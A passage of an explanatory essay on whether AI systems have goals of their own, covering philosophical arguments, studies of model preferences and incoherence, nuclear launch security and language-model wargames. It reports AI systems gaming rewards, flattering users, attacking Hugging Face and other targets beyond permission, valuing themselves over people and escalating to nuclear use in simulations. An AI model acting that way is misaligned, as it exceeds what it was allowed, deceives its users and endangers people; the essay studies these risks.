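Mueller argues that living things get their goals from the need to survive. An animal that didn't seek food or avoid danger would die, so it has goals without anyone's instructions. A machine has no such needs, so somebody has to tell it what to pursue. When a system games its score, he blames the instructions rather than concluding that the system has acquired its own goal. He adds that misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what people intended) had not appeared in deployed products.

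Reward hacking often looks like faulty instruction. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. OpenAI wanted the system to win but rewarded it for points, which is enough to explain the behavior without supposing that the system liked going in circles.

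Mueller's argument combines an empirical claim with a conceptual one. The empirical claim, that animals have needs because their ancestors survived, is ordinary biology. The conceptual claim is that goals must come from survival to count as a system's own. No experiment on a machine could refute this claim, but it is open to doubt. Natural selection preserved whatever behaviour happened to work, without specifying what animals should want. Reinforcement learning also preserves what works, and it can leave a model with tendencies that no developer wrote down. Mueller could answer that food benefits the hungry animal, while a high score does nothing for the model. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the model's tendencies weaker.

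Whether machines must be told their goals depends on what "told" means. You told the restaurant assistant to get a table, but OpenAI never told its internal model to cheat, and one of its training runs still reinforced complex cheating. If telling a model something includes rewarding it by accident, then machines must be told their goals almost by definition, because everything a model does comes from its training and its input. That isn't very reassuring, since developers may not know what they have told their models.

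Describing reward hacking as a result of faulty instructions is also a choice, but it suggests a testable prediction that clearer instructions should stop it. Replays with Claude Opus 4.7 showed that clearer instructions do help. But they didn't stop all of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and many of the agents in July knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Any fault in those cases was therefore not just in the wording of the request.

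The claim about deployed products is empirical, and events in 2026 have weakened it. Read narrowly, it still holds, because the models that broke into real organisations were taking security tests. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Read broadly, the claim was doubtful even when Mueller made it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The claim was reassuring mainly because it suggested that misbehaviour stayed in the laboratory, and in July 2026 the consequences reached an outside company.

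### Searle on motivation

The philosopher John Searle denied on different grounds that computers could have motives. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The man matches symbols so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Searle concluded that running a program, which also means following rules about symbols, can't be enough for understanding.

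Searle applied this to catastrophic risk in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes his claim that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In a passage quoted on the Oxford University Press blog, Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so from motives of their own, since "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations".

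A robot that had to find its own fuel might meet Mueller's condition for having goals, but it wouldn't meet Searle's if all it did was run a program.

Searle accepted that consciousness makes no difference to whether a computer can fly a plane or win at chess. He thought it mattered here because people were afraid of malice, and real malice requires consciousness. But the machine in the paper clip story destroys factories because it needs the metal, not out of malice. In an endnote quoted in Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Bostrom had said that he thought a machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this was irrelevant to his book. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, complains in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's review scarcely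 engages with Bostrom's ideas.

If Searle was right about minds, it would be a mistake to blame a machine for what it does, but we would still need a way to predict what it will do.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett, who told the story of the robot and the bomb, thought that we talk about goals in order to predict behavior. You could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the current through its circuits or working through its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, if treating a system as having a goal reliably predicts what it does, then the system has that goal, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really wants anything.

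One objection is that this view attributes goals too readily, since you can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted this consequence. But you can predict a thermostat just as easily from its mechanism, so attributing a goal to it adds little. A mechanical description of a chess program is too long to be practical, so attributing a goal to the program is much more useful for predicting its moves.

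*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal measure of goal-directedness that Matt MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea. The measure uses utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. An agent scores higher when a utility function predicts its behaviour better.

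A harder problem is that several goals may predict the same behaviour. Suppose a restaurant assistant always gets you a table. Its goal may be the table, or it may be a page that displays "booking confirmed". You might not be able to tell which until the page displays that message and the restaurant has no record of you. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof that observers can learn only so much about an agent's goals when its picture of the world is inaccurate. If an agent walks into a wall, for example, an observer may not be able to tell whether it meant to or didn't know the wall was there.

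Dennett's approach is useful to someone worried about risk because Mueller and Searle could both accept its predictions. Even if they treated "the agent wants to know how the scorer works" as a figure of speech, it would still be the best guide to what the agent does next.

### Any goal, and much the same means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine could therefore have the goal of making paper clips, although some people expect such a machine to be safe because it would realise that this is pointless. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not whether a clever machine is likely to have a terrible goal or where its goal would come from, so Mueller could accept it and add that people will supply the goal.

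Steve Omohundro's argument is more of a problem for Mueller because it begins with a goal that people supplied. Omohundro, an American computer scientist, imagined a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess. It infers that it would play better with more computing power, that it needs electricity, and that it can't play if someone turns it off. It may also decide to weaken its opponents. Its programmers asked only for chess, and it lacks an animal's need to survive, but staying switched on helps it achieve its goal. Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence.

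How far a system follows this reasoning depends on its goal and on the effort and resources the means require. An assistant whose goal is to book a restaurant table for Friday gains nothing from a second data centre, and the goal gives it no reason to keep running after Friday. The danger is greater with open-ended goals, such as playing chess as well as possible, because more resources always help. The argument also assumes that the system looks for means well outside its usual work, which chess programs don't do.

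### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon centred their criticism on that assumption. (Vincent Müller's argument is quite different from Milton Mueller's.) They reconstruct the standard case for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

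Some argue that the premise about control requires a general intelligence, like a human's but greater, which can notice that it has been working on the wrong problem. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program is like the foot soldier. It plays better than any human but deals only with the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to go beyond the game, a step they connect with the frame problem.

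Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that can realise what is relevant to its goal couldn't also realise that it should reconsider the goal.

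Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that all intelligence is instrumental and that no second kind is needed. A superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but it would have to judge any alternative by its current goal, because it has no other standard of comparison. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips, when considering whether to protect ecosystems instead, would compare how many paper clips each choice leads to, and so would nearly always keep its goal.

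Häggström allows an exception. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paper clip maker, but offers to preserve a mountain of paper clips if the paper clip maker adopts a new goal. The paper clip maker should accept, because accepting results in more paper clips.

He also finds the complaint that moral thoughts are out of the program's reach ambiguous. It could mean that the program is unable to consider a thought, or that it considers the thought and rejects it. No superintelligent machine would have trouble understanding the statement that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program will judge the statement false. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program can agree that the statement is true and not care.

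Häggström admits that this reply could fail if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and knowing them is enough to make it act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. If each claim independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three held would be only about 51 per cent. Objective morality might also turn out not to favour our survival. Häggström concedes that his own reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes from the start that a machine can have a stable final goal.

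Häggström's reply seems stronger on the logical point. Müller and Cannon show that a machine able to look beyond its task might also reconsider its goal, but the risk argument fails only if it would actually do so. The incidents of 2026 are a small test of this, and the systems involved, which were far from superintelligent, were better at finding new means than at questioning them. Agents that were supposed to attack one program looked beyond it and found another company, which is the kind of step Müller and Cannon said a Go program couldn't take. Yet most of them went ahead with the attack, and in the replays Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever questioned whether it had permission unless researchers asked.

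Müller and Cannon accept that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe. This is the danger that concerns most people who work on AI safety, so much of the dispute is about what to call it.

### Useful agents and consistent ones

Häggström's machine has a single, definite goal. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questioned in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) whether real systems will be like that. She argued that companies want agents that get things done, but that such agents don't have to consistently maximise one thing. People hold down jobs, raise children and run companies while wanting incompatible things. A booking service needs an agent that can find a table when the first restaurant is full, and has no use for one that tries to maximise the total number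 of booked tables.

The usual reply is that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers Thai food to Italian, Italian to Mexican, and Mexican to Thai, and will pay £1 to exchange a booking for one it prefers. If it starts with an Italian booking, someone could sell it a swap to Thai, then to Mexican, then back to Italian, leaving it with its original booking and £3 poorer. An agent that notices such losses has a reason to become more consistent. But few agents meet anyone who exploits them so systematically, and Grace argues that the pressure to become consistent may be too weak to produce a maximiser.

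Researchers can test whether a model's preferences go round in circles like this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked only about the most informative ones.

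They then looked at sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The figure was below 1 per cent in the largest models. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and changed them less when the question was asked differently.

To turn the answers into a utility function, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies a little each time. Each outcome x has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

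P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth one unit more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in AI, some of them disturbing, including cases where a model valued itself above people.

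Critics mostly doubted that the answers reveal values. A model's answer to an artificial question may differ from what it does in a real task, as is often true of people. Forced choices also produce odd habits. A model with no preference may always answer "A". The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that such a model would be counted as indifferent, but not everyone was satisfied with this approach. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a discussion of related measurements, thought that models probably did have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but that the size of these preferences, and probably their direction, changed with the framing. The commenter also considered "utility maximizer" a large overstatement.

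Even perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't amount to a purpose. Someone who has read thousands of restaurant reviews could rank 500 restaurants consistently without being hungry. The study is good evidence that a model's opinions are not a random jumble of its training text, but much weaker evidence that the model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. It also doesn't settle whose values those preferences reflect, because developers deliberately train their models to express certain attitudes.

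### Purposeful and random failures

Another approach is to look at what happens when models go wrong. A model with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. A model with no stable goal should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities with an old formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose you ask an assistant many times to book a table for eight o'clock. If it always books nine, its average is an hour off and its results don't vary, so all the error is bias. If it books seven half the time and nine the other half, its average is right, so all the error is variance. The average squared error is the same in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share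 of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the assistant that always books nine and 1 for the other.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about a model's attitudes to risk and safety. For the programming problems, they recorded which automatic tests the code passed. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

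*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* objects that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. In the main experiment, Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, which tends to be greater for harder questions. They acknowledge that this selects for difficulty, so they also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate. This controls for differences between questions, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

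Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were as consistent as those of smaller models or less so, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these models got bigger, but bias fell much faster, which means the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

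Hägele and colleagues inferred that advanced AI would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue the wrong goal. The LessWrong user RobertM disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that variance can make up a high share of a model's error even when there is hardly any error, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured. They had studied only whether errors are consistent between separate attempts, not whether errors within one attempt fit together. The researchers also accepted that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, but they stood by the main result.

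An agent can be inconsistent between attempts and still pursue a goal within an attempt. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of AISI's simulated runs. If each run scores 1 for a completed attack and 0 otherwise, and 0 is the right result, the average squared error is 0.292. The squared bias is 0.292², or about 0.085, and the variance is the remaining 0.207, so about 71 per cent of the error counts as incoherence. But each completed attack was a long series of steps that served a single end. Similarly, a burglar who breaks into three houses out of ten is inconsistent by this measure, but acts deliberately in all three break-ins.

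Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion. Part of the bias can come from training, if developers reward something other than what they want. The researchers believe their tasks were largely free of this problem, since a multiple-choice question has a correct answer. They worry that where the reward is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve and get better at pursuing the wrong thing. Reward hacking is this kind of failure, so the study gives little reassurance about the incidents of 2026. It is better evidence against the fear that a model trained on the right objective will develop a consistent wrong one by itself, though all the models in it date from 2025 or earlier.

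One commenter noted that a less coherent agent could still overpower a more coherent one if its advantage in intelligence was large enough.

### Looking for a goal inside a model

Different goals can produce the same behaviour, so Arghal and colleagues also recorded the numbers inside a model's network as it worked. DeepMind's measure of goal-directedness used only behaviour. In the study, which first appeared in February 2026, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid, one square at a time, to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model always received the whole map.

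In some grids the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

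Nobody had assigned the key as a goal, and reaching the model's actual goal didn't require it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, which they bring in many games, and sometimes failed to suppress the association. Whether this is called a very small purpose of the model's own or just a bad habit, the model's behavior is the same.

Researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to read what is on each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal and the model's own position within a square or two, but was worse at walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using a slightly wrong map. However, some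 of that agreement must be luck, because there are only four directions to choose from. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the recovered map.

A second probe tried to predict the model's next moves from its internal state at a single moment. The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, which is low but well above the roughly 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. So the model seems to contain a rough plan as well as a rough map.

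It is difficult to show that the model uses either of them, because a probe can find information that plays no role in what the network does. When Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the internal numbers with those from a different grid, the model's choices changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once. They leave open whether the information the probe finds causes the model's choices. A method that could settle this for large agents would be very useful, since it might show whether an assistant was pursuing the table or the confirmation page before the two goals led to different actions.

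### How much purpose the risk argument needs

Much of the case for serious risk would survive even if Mueller is right that machines get their goals from people and Searle is right that no computer wants anything. A person who wants to attack a network can supply the purpose, and accidents can happen without one. Omohundro's chess machine gets its goal from its programmers, and so does an agent that breaks into another company in an attempt to pass a test. These cases require a system that pursues the goal it was given, or what its training rewarded, and searches beyond the obvious means.

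In the most extreme scenarios, a system works against people for months, hides what it is doing and resists correction. To do this, it would need an aim that outlasts a single task and is strong enough to override new instructions. If many copies were involved, they would have to share the aim or pass it on. These conditions are demanding, and Grace's doubts and the results of Hägele and colleagues are good reasons not to assume that ordinary training will meet them. But they do not include consciousness or a struggle for survival. The aim could be one that people assigned or one that training reinforced by mistake.

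Whether a purpose is the machine's own matters less to the risk argument than how long the purpose lasts and how widely it applies. Researchers could test both by giving one model many unrelated jobs, such as booking tables, repairing software and sorting invoices, and checking whether it keeps steering towards the same result that nobody asked for. An agent that cheats on one impossible test has a problem confined to that task. But if the same model quietly gathered login details in every job, whether or not they helped, it would be hard to explain its behaviour by the instructions for any one job.

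## From broken codes to missile launch

In the missile illustration, an AI system breaks a code, uses it to get into a military network, and launches missiles from there. A lasting purpose would not be enough for the system to succeed, because each step also has to be possible. For some steps, that depends more on how people designed the equipment than on how capable the system is.

### Three ways to break a code

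"Breaking a code" can mean defeating a cipher (a procedure for scrambling messages), finding a flaw in software that uses the cipher, or stealing the key (the secret number that unscrambles the messages).

The direct way to defeat a cipher is to try every key. A 128-bit key is a row of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need

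3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds

to try them all, which is more than ten trillion years. On average it would find the right key about halfway through. A billion such machines working together would still need about 11,000 years for the whole search.

Skill at planning makes no difference when an agent is guessing a key, because a wrong guess rules out only that key. An agent usually learns more from a failed attack on a network, such as which version of a program the target runs.

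Only a mathematical weakness in the cipher would make the search much shorter. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues published an attack on the 128-bit version of AES, a widely used cipher, that was only about four times faster than trying every key. An AI system exceptionally good at mathematics might find a better attack, but nobody knows whether one exists.

A program can also have a security flaw even when its cipher is sound. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Without breaking the cipher, an attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which sometimes included its secret key.

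Models in 2026 are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as the attacks on Hugging Face and on AISI's Zero Energy range showed. But neither target was a military encryption system, and outsiders know little about how such systems are built.

Stealing a key is often easier still. The agent that attacked a Greek government body used keys that nobody had changed since 2022, and Gemini got into one company by guessing a password. Planning helps a lot with this kind of code-breaking because the agent has to work out where a key might be and what it opens.

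### What a nuclear launch requires

The American launch procedure is unusually well documented. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. In outline, a launch in response to an attack would go like this:

1. Warning systems report a possible attack, and the president holds an emergency conference with military and civilian leaders.
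2. The president chooses one of several prepared plans or, if there is time, asks for another.
3. The president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card that he carries.
4. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, which prepares the weapons.
5. The crews receive the order, check that it is valid, and carry it out.

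Strategic Command plans for the chance that the last step will fail. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes a definition from one of the command's instructions concerning the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". Many weapons also contain coded devices that prevent them from arming without the right input.

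Breaking a cipher would not get an attacker through this procedure. A system that could decrypt every message Strategic Command sent last year would still lack the authority to order a launch. It would need a new message that a crew accepts as valid today. If each authentication code is random and works only once, the old codes contain no information about the next one.

The procedure also runs partly on separate networks. Until 2019, a system that relayed messages to American missile crews used computers with eight-inch floppy disks and had no internet connection. People still carry data in and out of isolated networks, so separation is not perfect protection. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges on such a network, probably on a USB drive. But a well-resourced team that knew the equipment built Stuxnet, and the worm had to damage machines, not forge an order. Designers of nuclear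 systems have also long thought about security. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, credits the nuclear programme with a vast range of security technology.

Human crews protect against a forged launch order better than against a bad one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, service members must carry out all legal launch orders, and the system prioritizes speed. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal.

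The information that reaches the president is therefore a weaker point than the order itself. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. If an AI system misread the evidence, or an attacker tampered with it, the president might issue an authentic order for a bad reason. The system would not have to break any code, and a person would supply both the purpose and the authority.

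Some analysts think this fear is exaggerated. They argue that a president would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, and could wait because some American forces would survive a first strike. That seems a fair reply for a single faulty sensor in peacetime, but it is less convincing in a crisis where several sources appear to agree because the same software summarised them all.

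### Conventional missiles and drones

Missiles have guided themselves for decades. Cruise missiles of the 1980s could correct their course by comparing the ground below with a stored map, using software far simpler than a language model. Someone who took control of a launcher would therefore not need to be good at guidance, which the illustration treats as a skill that an AI system might bring to the attack.

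Software also does more of the targeting for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes Project Maven, an American military system that analyses drone video to identify possible targets. Central Command later used Claude through a version of Maven. Some drones in the war in Ukraine can keep following an operator's chosen target after jamming cuts the radio link.

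American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) would require designers to ensure that operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

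A conventional strike doesn't need the president's codes, and officers well below the president can often authorise one. An attacker would have fewer barriers to get past, and an AI system that people had put in charge of selecting targets might face hardly any. This scenario is more plausible than the nuclear one, though it would usually do much less damage. But none of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 described earlier involved an AI system taking over a weapon.

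### Models that lead countries

Several researchers have had language models play national leaders to test whether an AI system would use nuclear weapons if it controlled them.

Rivera and colleagues created a world of eight fictional countries, named after colours and loosely based on real ones. The same model played all eight leaders for 14 simulated days. Each day, it could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, one following an invasion, and one following a cyberattack.

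GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21 per cent of its actions from the neutral start, or a little more than once per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons about 7 per cent of the time and once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

These models are old, and Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept. The countries had conflicting goals from the beginning, and different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. The study is useful mainly as a starting point for newer work.

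*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models and a longer, more detailed game. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

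On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then secretly chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent. The models differed a good deal:

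| Model | Used tactical weapons or went further (% of its games) | Reached strategic threats or went further (%) | Reached full nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the games it played against itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. In both GPT-5.2 cases, a rule that simulated accidents replaced the model's less extreme choice with full nuclear war.

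Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The models' reasoning was often sophisticated. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which made its announcements believable. On mid-level actions, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. The models also formed detailed views of their opponents, but sometimes misjudged them. In one game, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

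In Payne's games, the models kept track of an opponent over many turns and chose actions for their expected effects, which is evidence that models can connect military means to political ends. But Payne had given them the role, the crisis and the aim, so the games provide little evidence about what goals a model would pursue without those instructions.

### What the rate of nuclear use means

The games rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead ended the game. This helps explain how GPT-5.2 could win from behind with a threat. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but a leader who refused to escalate against an aggressive opponent would usually lose. A model that played well might therefore use nuclear weapons often, even if it would never recommend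 them to a real government.

The accident rule also pushed the results toward escalation because, as *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out, accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. This happened 46 times in the 21 games, and Payne's totals include the resulting actions.

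A rate per game can also make the models' behaviour sound more extreme than it was. According to the critique, tactical strikes on military targets, or anything worse, made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so the models made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). The choices were not independent, but the calculation shows that the rate per action and the rate per game can both be right. Someone worried about a real war would still care more about the rate per game, since even one nuclear strike would be a disaster.

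Some of the confusion came from coverage of the study. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) has nuclear threats in its headline, while a quotation from Payne further down gives the same percentage for the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons. These are separate findings. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used tactical weapons in 95 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* adds that the study had not been peer reviewed.

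Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They also offer a plausible explanation for the models' aggression. The classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Models learn from these books and public statements but cannot learn from the private discussions in which officials express doubts.

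The scoring rule and the accidents don't explain everything, because all three models played under the same rules yet behaved quite differently. Payne also included eight options for making concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him as saying the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

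*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study without a scoring rule, found much less nuclear use. Specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. A model read each scenario and recommended one option from a list, rather than playing a game. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers from eight models.

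In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, which made up 22 per cent of GLM's answers. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, in 58 per cent.

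The advice was not very stable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. That figure alone could fit fairly stable advice, since a model that favoured one answer 85 per cent of the time would repeat it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. But such a model would also give the same answer at least four times out of five on about 84 per cent of prompts. The real figure was 67 per cent, so the models must have been much less consistent on some prompts.

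The answers also changed with details that may or may not justify a different recommendation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, which matters because some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could get access to a weapon. A model could launch a missile just by choosing an item from a list, with no card with codes, separate network or crew involved. The results are relevant to what a model might advise, or do if somebody gave it control.

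The models might behave differently if they knew that the weapons were real, but a model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake with the real internet, explaining away one sign after another that it was real.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle.

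The promises differ in how much they cover. *Nuclear command and control*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes an American commitment, shared with Britain and France, to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" might extend the promise beyond the launch to the analysis that reaches a president. But it is unclear whether using software to sort satellite images counts as a critical action, or whether having a person read the software's summary would satisfy the commitment.

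The United States has also put the principle into law. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes Section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defence act, which says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The section's title includes the phrase "sense of Congress", according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The quoted wording sets a policy and doesn't ban any particular system.

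A Senate bill would go further and prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. Another bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) lists nuclear command and control among the military uses of AI that carry especially serious consequences.

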